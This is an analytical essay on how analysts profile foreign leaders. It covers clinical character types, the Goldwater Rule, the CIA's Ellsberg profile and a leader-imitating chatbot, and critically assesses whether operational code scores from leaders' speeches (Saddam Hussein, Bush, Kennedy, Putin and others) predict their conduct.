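Post based his boldest predictions on a leader's character type. Clinicians identify this type partly from the leader's ego defenses, which are habitual ways of controlling unwelcome feelings. A person might explain such feelings away with cool reasoning (intellectualization) or attribute them to someone else (projection). Post held that stress exaggerates these habits and that aging does too, so that older people become caricatures of themselves. If so, a character type should be most useful in a crisis, when governments most need a forecast.

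Post described three types at length. The first two are common among political leaders. The third is rarer, but he thought it could be catastrophic.

| | Narcissistic | Obsessive-compulsive | Paranoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main concern | Admiration | Avoiding mistakes | Protection from enemies |
| Information | Resists being told anything new, since that would show ignorance | Demands endless detail and loses sight of the whole | Searches for proof of a threat and dismisses the rest |
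| Advisers | Collects flatterers and drops critics | Finds it hard to delegate | Trusts a handful, or sets advisers against one another |
| In a crisis | Asks how it will affect his reputation | Delays, then takes a middle course that keeps his options open | Acts early and may strike first |
| In negotiations | Goes back on commitments when circumstances change | Keeps his word | Offers concessions only to put the enemy off guard |

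Suppose a neighboring country holds a large military exercise near the border. An obsessive-compulsive leader would ask for more reports and perhaps send a few more troops. A paranoid one would take the exercise as cover for an invasion and might attack before it ended. A narcissistic one would be the hardest to predict, because his response would depend on whether he thought he would look better as a peacemaker or a war hero.

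Post stressed that most leaders are mixtures of types, which makes the table harder to apply. The narcissistic label is also a problem because it fits so many politicians. Post thought that removing the narcissists would noticeably reduce the number of public figures. Dekleva's *Leadership Analysis and Political Psychology in the 21st Century* (2018), by a psychiatrist who wrote profiles with Post, compares calling a leader narcissistic to calling a bright person smart. The label won't help a government tell the leaders it deals with apart if most of them are narcissistic.

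Labeling a leader paranoid carries a different risk. The analyst will distrust every concession, as Dulles did with the Soviet Union, and so begin to reason the way Post says paranoid people do.

### Clinical judgment and word counts

Verb and trait counts show how a leader compares with other leaders. Post mainly compared a leader with his own past, on the principle that a person's past reactions are the best guide to how he will react in similar circumstances. He could use evidence that word counts leave out, such as an illness, a feud or an ambassador's anecdote. But two psychiatrists may disagree about a leader's character, while two analysts who run the same program on the same speech get the same score. Post wrote that well-trained clinicians reliably identify the same ego defenses, but he gave no figure for how often they agree.

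He also thought that character determines how far an analyst can rely on a leader's words. An obsessive-compulsive leader's written goals are a good guide to his intentions, whereas a narcissist says whatever will win support at that moment. If so, a narcissist's operational code scores would mostly reflect what his audiences wanted to hear, and the analyst would need to know his character before deciding whether to score his language. This advice is hard to follow because there is no dependable way to recognize a narcissist at a distance.

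Psychiatrists form their ideas of these types by treating patients, who can correct them when they are wrong. In a thesis on profiles of terrorists and hostile leaders, Geoghegan (2016) criticizes what he calls "clinical parallelism", in which the profiler assumes that the life of someone he has never treated follows the pattern of a clinical case. For example, if narcissistic patients often had a certain kind of childhood, the profiler may assume that the leader had one too, and then use it to explain the leader's conduct.

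Some people at the CIA had similar doubts. Post's former colleague remembers them asking how anyone could know what was in Saddam Hussein's mind without having had him on a couch. The colleague found Post's insights extremely helpful for predicting behavior. Dekleva, who also admires the work, acknowledges that nobody has rigorously tested its results.

Wilder says she knows an assessment has succeeded when the official she is briefing recognizes the leader in it, usually from having dealt with him. This is a useful check, because someone who has met the leader may notice a mistake. But people also recognize themselves and others in descriptions that would fit almost anyone. In 1948 the psychologist Bertram Forer gave 39 students what each believed was an individual personality assessment. They had all received the same text, and on average they rated its accuracy at about 4.3 out of 5.

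### Profiling without an examination or consent

In 1964 the magazine *Fact* asked American psychiatrists whether Barry Goldwater, the Republican presidential candidate, was psychologically fit for the office. It announced that 1,189 had said no, and Goldwater sued for libel and won. In 1973 the American Psychiatric Association adopted the Goldwater Rule, which bars psychiatrists from offering a professional opinion about a public figure unless they have examined the person and have permission to speak. The association reaffirmed the rule in March 2017, after several psychiatrists published their views of Donald Trump.

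No foreign leader is likely to let the CIA examine them or to consent to a profile. The argument for exempting government work is that the rule exists to stop psychiatrists from embarrassing people, and their own profession, in the press. A classified profile doesn't do this and may help a president avoid a war. Dekleva notes that the rule doesn't explicitly address who a profile is for. He wants the association to revise it, partly because he fears it will discourage younger psychiatrists from entering the field.

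Secrecy protects the leader's reputation but doesn't make the opinion more accurate. If a psychiatrist needs to examine somebody before judging him on television, it is hard to see why he could skip the examination when advising a president, who can do far more harm with a mistaken opinion than a television audience can. The better argument for the exemption is that presidents will form a view of foreign leaders anyway, and a careful assessment that states its uncertainties is likely to be better than a hunch. This argument doesn't cover the profiles Post published after leaving the CIA, including one of Trump.

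The agency's clinicians try to stay within the rule's spirit by not diagnosing people they haven't met. If Wilder sees signs of a personality disorder, she describes them without medical terms, in what she jokingly calls a code for other psychologists. Her colleagues try to work out the diagnosis from her report, and she considers the job well done if they can. This spares the reader jargon, but the clinician has still made a diagnosis.

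The case for an exemption is weakest when the subject is a citizen of the profiler's own country. In June 1971 Daniel Ellsberg, a former Pentagon and RAND analyst, gave newspapers the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of American policy in Vietnam. The Nixon White House asked the CIA for a psychological profile of him, although the law that created the agency barred it from any internal security role. The CIA's director, Richard Helms, approved the request, and the agency gave the work to its medical office, where Post's program had begun.

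The first profile, delivered in August, suggested that Ellsberg had acted out of what he saw as a higher patriotism. That was little use to officials who wanted to destroy his public image. In September a team working for the White House broke into the office of Lewis Fielding, Ellsberg's former psychiatrist, to look for damaging material. The CIA supplied a second profile in November. The judge in Ellsberg's trial dismissed all charges in May 1973 because of government misconduct, including the break-in. The CIA's psychiatrists had written for a confidential client, as the argument for exemption requires, but they had no control over how the client meant to use their work.

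### A chatbot that plays the leader

The CIA has also built a chatbot that lets its analysts question imitations of foreign presidents and prime ministers. *CIA's chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), a *New York Times* article reprinted in Malaysia's *The Star*, reports that the agency developed it over about two years. Nand Mulchandani, then the CIA's chief technology officer, called it a fantastic example of an application that the agency could deploy quickly and cheaply. The article gives no evidence of how closely the chatbot's answers match what the real leaders say or do.

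An analyst could use such a tool to rehearse a meeting or look for objections she had not considered. Treating its answers as evidence about the leader would be riskier. In an Associated Press report republished by Fortune (2024), Mulchandani said that analysts must be able to show "with absolute certainty" where information comes from. He was discussing generative AI in general, but this is especially difficult with a chatbot that imitates a leader. If the chatbot's answer is to refuse to give up a disputed island, that answer may be based on a speech, an intelligence report or only the way leaders usually talk about islands. The chatbot will also normally produce an answer where the evidence runs out, whereas a written profile can leave a gap.

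The CIA could test the tool by asking it about decisions the real leader has not yet made and recording the answers. Past decisions would be a much easier test, since news reports about them may already be in the model's training data.

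## Do a leader's public words show his private beliefs?

A psychiatrist who studies a president's interviews, a program that counts his verbs and a chatbot that imitates him all depend heavily on what he has said in public. But a politician often has reasons not to say publicly what he thinks. Speechwriters draft much of what he reads out, he adjusts the rest to suit his audience, and sometimes he wants to deceive a foreign government. If he acts on beliefs that he reveals only to his colleagues, a profile based on his speeches may be wrong however carefully the analyst scores them.

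David Winter scored the motives expressed in letters from Kennedy to Khrushchev during the Cuban missile crisis. But a committee composed Kennedy's letters, according to the historian Sheldon Stern in History News Network's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Myth You Probably Believe*. Their power imagery may therefore reflect the officials who wrote them as much as Kennedy. This matters less for forecasting the government's actions, because the same officials were advising Kennedy on his next move.

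Kennedy's advisers had to judge Khrushchev's sincerity during the same crisis. On 26 October 1962 Khrushchev privately offered to remove his missiles from Cuba if the United States promised not to invade. The next day Moscow publicly demanded that the Americans also remove their missiles from Turkey. In Macmillan's *Executive Committee Meeting Excerpts, October 27, 1962*, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, suggests that the Soviets might be following a private track and a public one meant to confuse matters. Kennedy thought this was possible. But the public demand was real, and Kennedy secretly agreed to meet it.

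After WikiLeaks published American diplomatic cables in 2010, the Afghan president, Hamid Karzai, took the view that casual private remarks may not reflect a person's considered position, contrary to the common assumption that private words are the honest ones. Dorf (2010), in *What do you really think?*, argued that this view is right at least some of the time. For example, a leader may grumble to a friend about an ally he has no intention of abandoning.

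Leaders also deceive people in private. History News Network's *The Trollope Ploy Myth Lives On* recounts how Kennedy, after the Cuban missile crisis, falsely told former president Dwight Eisenhower that he had not been able to make a deal over the missiles in Turkey. Researchers who compare public with private speech can therefore learn whether a leader is consistent across audiences, but a consistent leader may still be insincere.

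### Johnson and Kennedy

In *The political universe of Lyndon B. Johnson and his advisors* (2000), Stephen Walker and Mark Schafer used verb counts to study the period before Johnson bombed North Vietnam and sent ground troops to the South. They compared Johnson's public statements about Vietnam with his advisers' private memoranda and found differences. They also found that Johnson's public scores varied by period and by topic (domestic affairs, foreign affairs or Vietnam).

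The comparison with the advisers can't show whether Johnson was candid in public, because the speakers differ as well as the settings, and the advisers may have disagreed with him. His recorded telephone calls are better evidence. In May 1964 he told McGeorge Bundy, his national security adviser, that he did not think Vietnam was worth fighting for and did not think the United States could get out. A verb count could easily miss this doubt, since Johnson could think the war was a mistake and still describe North Vietnam as hostile.

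Gregory Marfleet scored both Kennedy's public statements during the Cuban missile crisis and newly available records of his private deliberations, and found that he was belligerent in private at first. This fits the recording of 16 October, in which Kennedy leaned toward an air strike. He told the public nothing about the crisis until 22 October, when he announced a blockade instead.

Later in the crisis, according to History News Network, Kennedy's advisers urged him to take steps such as seizing a Soviet ship that had already turned around, or attacking anti-aircraft missile sites at once if they shot down an American plane. In these meetings he mostly set aside the Cold War rhetoric he had used in public. His speeches seem to have understated his willingness to use force at the start of the crisis and overstated it by the end.

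Jonathan Renshon compared Kennedy's public and private statements again in 2009 and concluded, more favorably, that the public ones were a fair guide to his private beliefs. Both researchers could be right, because a leader's average scores may be similar in public and in private even if they diverge for a few days in a crisis, when a foreign government most needs to know what he thinks.

The White House recordings aren't perfect evidence either. Welch and Blight, in *The Eleventh Hour of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, praise the candor of the recordings, since almost no one in the room knew about the microphones. But Kennedy did know, so he could have spoken with historians in mind.

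Even insincere public words can help a forecaster if the leader finds it hard to go back on them. The political scientist James Fearon argued in 1994 that leaders suffer politically at home if they make a public threat and then back down, an effect he called audience costs. But the historian Marc Trachtenberg doubts that Kennedy felt bound by his strong public statements on Vietnam. He argues that Kennedy did not consider himself committed to preventing South Vietnam's defeat whatever it took.

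A foreign government can also study the private messages that a leader sends it. The political scientist Eric Min studied more than 18,000 declassified documents from the Berlin crisis of 1958 to 1963. He found that private messages gave the White House more precise information than public statements did, but that material actions influenced its beliefs more than either. Min measured what persuaded American officials, who may have misjudged Khrushchev.

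### Saddam Hussein's tapes

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American forces found thousands of recordings of Saddam Hussein's private meetings and telephone calls. He had wanted a record of what his ministers promised. In January 1981, after a series of confusing calls with his generals, he ordered his staff to record all telephone calls. He did not expect outsiders to hear the tapes.

Stephen Dyson and Alexandra Raleigh used the transcripts to compare about 58,000 words of Saddam's private speech with 330,000 words from his public speeches and interviews between 1977 and 2000. They measured P-1 and I-1 from the operational code, and control and complexity from Hermann's trait analysis. The table shows how far Saddam's scores were from the average for 110 world leaders, in standard deviations.

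| | All topics, private | All topics, public | United States, private | United States, public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How friendly others are (P-1) | −1.21 | −1.05 | −0.79 | −2.11 |
| How cooperative his own side is (I-1) | −1.87 | −1.27 | −4.53 | −1.13 |
| Belief in ability to control events | +1.25 | +0.50 | +1.25 | +0.75 |
| Conceptual complexity | +0.25 | −0.75 | +1.50 | −0.50 |

Over all topics, Saddam seems to have been much the same in public and in private. He described a hostile world, preferred conflict more than most leaders and believed he could control events. The main difference is that he saw more sides of a question in private. Dyson and Raleigh made the same comparisons for his remarks about Iran and Israel, which gave 16 pairs of scores in all. In 13 pairs, the public and private scores were on the same side of the average. Dyson and Raleigh also counted 13 pairs as no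 more than one standard deviation apart, although the scores in their appendix give 12.

They concluded that private beliefs can be inferred from public speech. But random scores would fall on the same side of the average about half the time, so this is a lenient standard. The 16 pairs also overlap, because the scores for all topics include what he said about the three countries.

Saddam's public and private statements agreed least on the United States, whose analysts had the most reason to study him. His I-1 score on that subject was 0.37 in public and −0.14 in private, which means that about 31 per cent of the actions he attributed to himself and Iraq in his public statements were hostile, compared with 57 per cent in his private ones. An American analyst who had only the speeches would have thought him much readier to cooperate than he sounded in his own meetings.

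The private remarks about the United States came to only about 7,000 words. If they contained verbs at the same rate as the speeches that Luengas scored, and Saddam was the subject as often as an average leader is, the private score is based on about 48 verbs. Its standard error would be about 0.14. The gap of 0.51 is more than three times that, so the small sample probably doesn't explain all of it.

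The choice of texts may explain some of the difference between the public and private Saddam. Most of the private material came from a published volume whose editors had selected discussions of national security and cut passages they found rambling. A man planning a war with his generals will naturally talk about hostile acts by his own side. Translation may also account for some of the difference, because an American service that monitored foreign broadcasts translated most of the public speeches, while archivists translated the captured tapes.

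In public, Saddam described the United States as more hostile and Iraq as more peaceful than he did in private, as one would expect of propaganda. But when he spoke about Iran, he described both Iran and Iraq as more hostile in private than in public. Analysts therefore cannot rely on always adding hostility to a leader's public description of himself and subtracting it from his description of his enemy.

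The four measures also miss much of what a leader may conceal. Saddam's Ba'ath party insisted on secularism in public, but at a meeting in 1986 he discussed opening a dialogue with the Muslim Brotherhood, an Islamist movement. Middle East Forum's *Do Tyrants Heed Their Minions?* describes a study of this meeting, which found that senior party members could still sometimes speak almost freely. An analyst would have wanted to know about such a change of policy, but it need not have affected how often Saddam used hostile verbs.

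These cases are also hard to generalize from. Researchers have large private records for only a few powerful men, including Hitler, Kennedy, Johnson, Nixon, Kissinger and Saddam, and few Western politicians have taped themselves since Watergate. A dictator who doesn't have to win a contested election may have less reason to hide his views than a prime minister who must keep a coalition together. If so, we can infer little from Saddam's consistency about whether prime ministers believe what they say in public.

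### When somebody else chooses the words

Hermann prefers interviews, but they only partly remove the speechwriter's influence, because leaders rehearse answers too, and an interviewer chooses the questions. With speeches, researchers can at least test whether a writer's style affects the scores. Yamashiro (2017), in *Religious Influences on Crisis Presidential Decision-Making*, removed the religious language from George W. Bush's foreign policy speeches by cutting whole sentences, including many about evil, and ran the speeches through Profiler Plus again.

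The scores for Bush's beliefs hardly changed. In the 15 speeches from the six months after the attacks of September 11, 2001, I-1 rose from 0.40 to 0.44 and I-2 from 0.13 to 0.18, and neither change was statistically significant. In the other periods, none of the belief scores moved by more than 0.02. The small shifts after September 11 are better evidence that the scores don't depend much on this part of Bush's style than they are for Yamashiro's interpretation that religion may have influenced his decisions. A speechwriter who helps decide what a speech is about could have a larger effect on the scores.

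Profiler Plus can interpret populists' sarcasm literally. Luengas nevertheless found that the program detected changes in the direction he expected when Donald Trump and Boris Johnson took office, though not when Narendra Modi did. If the program misreads a leader in the same way every year, the errors will partly cancel when an analyst compares him with his own past, but not when the analyst compares him with other leaders or when his style changes. If Post was right that narcissists say whatever wins support, their scores may change when they speak to different audiences.

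### Do beliefs hold still?

Even an accurate score describes what a leader believed when he spoke, but a forecaster needs to know what he will believe later. George's approach assumed that beliefs are fairly stable, since people tend to interpret new information to fit what they already think. Renshon (2008), in *Stability and Change in Belief Systems*, tested this assumption on Bush by scoring his foreign policy speeches in four periods. Yamashiro replicated the scores, some of which are below.

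| Period | Speeches | P-1, friendliness of others | P-2, optimism | P-4, control | I-1, cooperative strategy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the presidency, from 1998 | 4 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| In office before September 11 | 6 | 0.51 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.53 |
| Six months from September 11 | 15 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.40 |
| January to July 2007 | 13 | 0.29 | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.49 |

After the attacks, Bush described a less friendly world and became less optimistic about achieving his aims. His P-1 score, which measures how friendly a leader says the world is, fell from 0.51 to 0.21, slightly more than the standard deviation among the 168 politicians in Schafer's data. His I-1 score, which measures how cooperative a leader says his own side is, fell by much less in standard deviations. Even in 2007, with American troops fighting in Iraq and Afghanistan, it was above the average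 leader's.

In *Stability and change in the personality of a political leader*, Schuring (2018) cites Renshon's study as showing that September 11 permanently changed Bush's beliefs. Whether the change looks permanent depends on the baseline. By 2007 his P-1 had recovered only about a quarter of what it lost after the attacks, but it was just 0.08 below its level before he became president.

The scores also changed when Bush took office. His P-1 rose from 0.37 to 0.51, and the share of promises among his own verbs fell from 26 to 13 per cent. He may have come to see the world as friendlier, but he probably made fewer promises because he was no longer campaigning and could report what he had done as president. The occasions also differed. The six speeches from his first months in office included his inaugural address and remarks at the christening of an aircraft carrier, where a president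 has little reason to dwell on enemies.

A change of subject could even explain the whole fall after September 11. Suppose a president has a P-1 of 0.60 when he talks about trade and −0.20 when he talks about terrorism. If a tenth of the verbs he uses to describe what others do come from passages about terrorism, his overall score is (0.9 × 0.60) + (0.1 × −0.20) = 0.52. If half of them do, the score falls to 0.20. Bush's score fell in almost exactly the same way. The imaginary president's score falls because he is talking more about people he already thought hostile, not because he has changed his mind.

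Researchers can guard against this by scoring each topic separately, as Walker and his colleagues did with Jimmy Carter. Because only some of Carter's scores moved after the invasion of Afghanistan, a general change of tone can't explain the result. In another study that Schuring describes, Huiyun Feng found that all five of Mao Zedong's philosophical beliefs changed with the Korean War, when he felt threatened by the American intervention. It is also unclear whether Vladimir Putin's scores shifted after 2014 because his beliefs changed or because he was talking about different topics.

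Hermann's traits appear steadier. Schuring cites a 2015 study by Femke van Esch and Marij Swinkels, who found that most leaders' trait scores stayed fairly stable over time and across contexts, although some leaders' scores moved more. Researchers have tested the stability of traits less often than that of beliefs, because many took it for granted.

If a leader's scores are stable, they may describe his usual outlook well, but analysts can't tell from them that he is about to change his mind. If the scores move, analysts have to work out whether his beliefs have changed or only his subject, audience or job. The changes in Bush, Carter and Mao followed dramatic public events. An analyst who scored Bush's speeches in August 2001 could not have learned from them how he would react to the September 11 attacks. Scores from after the attacks could have helped analysts anticipate later decisions,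 such as the invasion of Iraq in March 2003.

To separate beliefs from circumstances, an analyst could compare speeches on one subject to one kind of audience, such as a leader's yearly addresses to the United Nations, but this leaves much less text. At the same rates as before, two speeches of 2,000 words would each contain about 50 verbs describing what others do. The standard error of the difference in P-1 would be about 0.18, so even a fall as large as Bush's would not be statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The analyst could combine several years of speeches to reduce the error, but would then be slow to notice that the leader had changed.

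## Do operational code scores predict what leaders do?

Even if a leader's scores are noisy and sometimes shift, they would be useful if his government tended to act in line with them. Researchers have tested this by comparing scores with records of government conduct. A forecaster also needs to know whether the scores predict better than a simple guess, such as that a government will do next month what it did last month, but researchers have mostly not made that comparison.

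### Bush and Clinton in four conflicts

Walker, Schafer and Young compared George H. W. Bush and Bill Clinton in *Presidential Operational Codes and Foreign Policy Conflicts in the Post-Cold War World* (1999). Bush faced Manuel Noriega's regime in Panama, which he overthrew by invading in December 1989, and Iraq after it seized Kuwait. Clinton faced the Bosnian Serbs and the military rulers of Haiti, who gave up power in 1994 when American troops were about to invade.

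Coders scored 12 speeches by Bush and 8 by Clinton by hand. The two presidents differed significantly on only three of 16 indices. Bush's own verbs included a larger share of promises (33 per cent, against 16 per cent for Clinton) and a smaller share of rewards (20 per cent, against 43 per cent), and Clinton switched more readily between words and deeds. Walker and colleagues inferred that Bush's administration would be less cooperative and less flexible in a conflict. The inference was debatable, since Bush scored slightly higher for cooperative strategy (an I-1 of 0.78, against 0.73).

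To measure conduct, the coders read reports in *The New York Times* and *The Washington Post*. They scored each side's words and deeds on the same scale as the verbs, from −3 to +3. Everything one side did before the other side next acted counted as a single move, and its score was the sum of the values. This gave 159 American moves, with these averages:

| President and opponent | After a cooperative move by the opponent | After a hostile move by the opponent |
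|---|---|---|
| Bush, Panama | −5.00 | −3.56 |
| Bush, Iraq | −3.89 | −4.24 |
| Clinton, Haiti | 0.40 | −10.07 |
| Clinton, Bosnian Serbs | −3.11 | −4.21 |

The two presidents showed no overall difference in hostility, contrary to the expectation that Bush would be less cooperative. But they differed in how they responded to their opponents (p = 0.035). Clinton's moves depended on what the other side had just done, while Bush did much the same regardless. This difference accounts for about 3 per cent of the variation in American moves after allowing for the other factors, equivalent to a correlation of about 0.17, which is close to what Newcomb found among boys at camp.

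The difference comes almost entirely from Haiti. Clinton's moves toward the Bosnian Serbs did not depend significantly on the Serbs' own moves, and Bush's did not depend on his opponents' in either conflict. Since only one president dealt with each opponent, the result may reflect the conflict in Haiti more than Clinton's character. In July 1993 Haiti's military leader signed an agreement to let the elected president return. The United Nations suspended its sanctions in August under the agreement and reimposed them in October when the military broke it. Any president who kept to that agreement would have looked responsive. The method of counting moves may also have exaggerated the pattern, because if the Haitian regime did nothing newsworthy for a few weeks, American threats and sanctions would be combined into one very hostile move.

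Clinton's scores don't quite match his behavior, either. In Haiti he switched between cooperation and conflict, but he and Bush scored almost the same on the index of this switching (I-4a), at 0.22 and 0.23. Clinton scored higher than Bush only on switching between words and deeds.

Walker and colleagues checked that each president's scores were fairly stable during his time in office and that the four opponents were about equally hostile during the conflicts, but they acknowledged that they had no data on how hostile relations had been beforehand. They explained the Haitian result by arguing that a president is freer to follow his own inclinations when the opponent is very weak. This agrees with Greenstein's point about less constraining situations, but each president faced only one such opponent.

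The study has two gaps as a test of forecasting. First, some of the speeches came after the conduct they were supposed to explain, because they were drawn from the whole of Bush's term and Clinton's first three years, and the article appeared after all four conflicts were over. Second, Walker and colleagues accounted for the opponent's previous move but not the president's own. An analyst who ignored the speeches and always guessed −4 would have come within one point of six of the eight averages in the table, all except the two for Haiti.

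### Blair, Clinton and Kosovo

Schafer and Walker (2006), in *Democratic leaders and the democratic peace*, compared Clinton with Tony Blair, the British prime minister, to learn whether leaders' beliefs help explain why democracies almost never go to war with one another. They concluded that their results supported the idea that democracies are peaceful only toward other democracies, rather than toward all states. They also found that Blair and Clinton had opposite styles in conflicts with non-democracies. According to *How Leaders' Beliefs Shape the Democratic Peace*, a summary of the study, Schafer and Walker connected the two leaders' beliefs with their governments' actions in the Kosovo crisis of the late 1990s.

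Blair and Clinton did disagree over Kosovo. When NATO began bombing Serbia in March 1999, Clinton said he did not intend to send ground troops to fight, while Blair soon pressed the alliance to prepare for a ground invasion. But the United States would have had to supply much of the invading army, so an American president had more reason to hesitate, whatever he believed. Comparing two leaders in one crisis can't separate the effect of their beliefs from that of their circumstances. This comparison also appeared seven years after the war.

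A leader's description of democracies as friendlier than other states is also hard to interpret. In the 1990s, France was Britain's ally and Serbia was its opponent. A British prime minister who accurately reported what each country did would get a higher P-1 score when talking about France than about Serbia, even if he had no particular belief about democracy.

### Fourteen prime ministers, month by month

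Kesgin's study of Israeli and Turkish prime ministers from November 1991 to 2009 covered far more behavior. He scored their unscripted remarks on foreign policy for each month. To measure conduct, he used a program that extracts who did what to whom from the opening sentences of news agency reports. He sorted each country's acts into verbal cooperation (such as a visit), material cooperation (such as aid), verbal conflict (such as a threat) and material conflict (such as an attack). He then tested how well the 16 operational code scores explained the monthly count of each kind of act.

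The table shows the percentage of month-to-month variation that the scores explained. With 16 predictors and 217 months, random numbers would explain about 7 per cent, and the adjusted figures correct for this. An adjusted figure at or below zero means the scores did no better than random numbers.

| Kind of act | Israel | Israel, adjusted | Turkey | Turkey, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbal cooperation | 5.4 | −2.2 | 5.4 | −2.1 |
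| Material cooperation | 6.0 | −1.5 | 4.9 | −2.7 |
| Verbal conflict | 13.5 | 6.5 | 7.1 | −0.4 |
| Material conflict | 11.4 | 4.4 | 12.6 | 5.6 |

(Kesgin's thesis misprints a sign in one of the adjusted figures and a decimal place in another. The versions here follow from his unadjusted figures.)

The scores therefore explained none of the variation in cooperation and, at best, about 6 per cent of the variation in conflict. No individual index was significant at the usual 5 per cent level for any kind of act in either country. Three of the 128 coefficients were significant at the looser 10 per cent level, where chance alone would produce about 13. One of the three was the opposite of what was expected, with Israel carrying out fewer acts of material cooperation when its prime minister's tactics sounded more cooperative. Kesgin also found no support for his prediction that governments would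 cooperate more when their prime ministers described a friendlier world.

The individual coefficients understate the scores' predictive value, because several indices contain the same information and the regression can't separate their effects. Taken together, the scores were significantly related to Israel's verbal conflict (p = 0.018) and Turkey's material conflict (p = 0.033). If the eight tests were independent and the scores had no predictive value, two or more significant results would occur about 6 per cent of the time. The real chance is probably higher, because one month of fighting tends to follow another, so the 217 months contain less information than 217 independent observations would.

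Kesgin also had so little text that noise in the scores could easily have hidden a real connection between beliefs and conduct. There were on average 1,000 words a month for the Turkish prime ministers, a quarter of the minimum that PsyCL recommends. At the rate Luengas found, that is about 32 codable verbs, of which perhaps 10 describe the prime minister's own side. The standard error of one month's I-1 would be about 0.27, while the seven prime ministers' averages ranged only from 0.47 to 0.59. Where a month had too few verbs, Kesgin combined it with the next month or two and gave each of those months the same score.

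Kesgin matched each month's scores with the same month's events, so the connections he did find aren't evidence that scores can forecast. If fighting breaks out on the third of the month, the prime minister will spend the rest of the month talking about attacks and reprisals, and his scores will become more hostile because of the fighting. Kesgin could have reduced this problem by using one month's scores to predict the next month's events, then checking whether the scores predicted those events better than the previous month's event count did.

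For Turkey, he did test one predictor that requires no psychology: reciprocity, which reflects how other countries were treating Turkey. He added it along with inflation and public opinion. Reciprocity was by far the best predictor of Turkey's verbal cooperation, and on its own it would have done better than the prime minister's scores alone. With the three additions, the adjusted share of variation explained rose from about zero to 20 per cent, although the figures imply that only about 75 months had data for all of them.

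The link Kesgin found between distrust of others and conflict was also modest, since all seven traits together explained less than 7 per cent of the variation before adjustment.

Some of the profiles are puzzling. Of the seven Israeli prime ministers, Yitzhak Shamir described the friendliest world and the most cooperative strategy. Shamir was a hard-liner who reportedly said after losing the 1992 election that he would have liked talks with the Palestinians to last ten years. Kesgin had only about 9,300 words from him, all from his last nine months in office. For Yitzhak Rabin, Shamir's successor, a forecaster would have drawn quite different conclusions from two different studies. Kesgin gave Rabin a P-1 score of 0.33, whereas Scott Crichlow had earlier scored him at 0.04. On belief in his own control over events, Rabin scored 0.30 in one study and 0.72 in the other. Crichlow coded only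 four of Rabin's speeches, by hand, while Kesgin used software on about 129,000 words of interviews and press conferences.

### What the larger data sets make possible

Researchers have often left psychology out of their models of foreign policy because they lacked data, and Schafer and Lambert built PsyCL partly to fix this. Schafer and Lambert (2022) provide scores for 130 leaders in 34 countries, with at least 4,000 words of text for each leader. For tests over time, their *Leader-Years* provides scores for 561 separate years of leaders' speech, each with at least 4,000 words.

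With 130 leaders, a researcher would have about a four in five chance of detecting a correlation of 0.25 between scores and conduct. If all 561 years were independent, the researcher would have the same chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.12, but they are not independent because many belong to the same leaders. The sample is still a great improvement on two presidents and four conflicts.

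Researchers could use the data for a proper forecasting test. They would estimate a formula relating scores to conduct from the years up to, say, 2010. Without changing the formula, they would then use each later year's scores to forecast what the government did the following year, and compare the errors with those from forecasting no change. Rare events would still be hard to forecast. If leaders started wars in 2 per cent of the 561 years, there would be only about 11 cases, and some would fall in the period reserved for testing.

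### Putin's scores before and after Crimea

Dyson and Parent's profile of Vladimir Putin allows a fairer test than the studies of conflicts already over, because they published their scores in April 2017, almost five years before he ordered the full-scale invasion of Ukraine. They collected everything he said in public on 13 foreign policy topics from his first day as acting president to the end of 2016. They scored each topic separately for each year, using 1,057,709 words from the Kremlin's English website. The table compares Putin's averages with those of their two groups of leaders.

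| | Putin | 11 mainstream leaders | 5 rogue leaders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friendliness of others (P-1) | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.15 |
| Control over events (P-4) | 0.34 | 0.26 | 0.18 |
| Cooperative strategy (I-1) | 0.66 | 0.60 | 0.35 |
| Share of own verbs that are punishments | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Dyson and Parent concluded that Putin's beliefs were mostly those of a mainstream leader. Their mainstream group included George W. Bush and Blair, who invaded Iraq in 2003, so a leader can closely resemble this group and still start a war.

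The low share of punishments is striking because Putin had by then used force in Chechnya, Georgia, Ukraine and Syria. It is low partly because a verb count can include only the acts a speaker admits to. In early March 2014 Putin denied that the soldiers without insignia who had seized Crimea were Russian, and he acknowledged their role only in April. Dyson and Parent warned that they could not assess his private beliefs about secret operations. They also found that his prepared remarks were slightly more cooperative than his answers to questions, probably because the remarks included ceremonial welcomes for visiting leaders.

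Averaging Putin's scores over 13 topics also hides large differences between topics. He was consistently friendliest about China and most hostile about terrorism. Dyson and Parent suggested that other governments could therefore oppose him on some issues and work with him on others.

His sense of control was significantly higher than that of either group. Dyson and Parent took this as evidence that he is driven by a desire for order and a fear of chaos. They traced the fear to Dresden in 1989, where he was a KGB officer when East Germany collapsed. A crowd threatened the KGB's building, and Soviet forces nearby told him they could not act without orders from Moscow, which was silent.

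The story is plausible, but the score provides little support for it. P-4 only measures how much a leader talks about his own side's actions, and he may do so because he feels secure, fears losing power, or keeps getting questions from interviewers about his plans. The idea that Putin fears chaos came mainly from his biographers and his own account of Dresden.

The most important result for a forecaster is that he described the United States, the European Union and NATO as more hostile from 2014. His average P-1 when speaking about them was 0.54 before 2014, slightly friendlier than the mainstream leaders' overall score, and 0.22 from 2014 to 2016, about the same as a rogue leader's. This means that the share of hostile acts among those he attributed to the West rose from about 23 to 39 per cent.

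To date the change more exactly, Dyson and Parent compared Putin's speeches on Ukraine, the United States and NATO in the 21 months before 28 February 2014 with those in the 21 months after. They found that he became more hostile after the intervention, but they found no rise in hostility leading up to it. Even accurate scores for every speech up to that date would have given an analyst no warning that he was about to seize Crimea.

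Dyson and Parent used this timing to argue that Putin is an opportunist. They would have expected earlier hostility if he had long planned to resist the expansion of Western organizations, as the political scientist John Mearsheimer believed. NATO made up only 2.8 per cent of what Putin said about foreign policy, less than China did. Michael McFaul, a former American ambassador to Russia, could not remember NATO expansion coming up in the Obama administration's meetings and calls with Putin and his colleague Dmitry Medvedev. In Dyson and Parent's view, Putin was reacting to the fall of Ukraine's president, Viktor Yanukovych, and blamed NATO afterward.

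The argument assumes that an average score shows what mattered to Putin. At the Munich security conference in February 2007, he called NATO's expansion a serious provocation. A sentence like that can express a settled grievance, but it has little effect on a score calculated from a year of speeches. Putin may also have kept his plans to himself.

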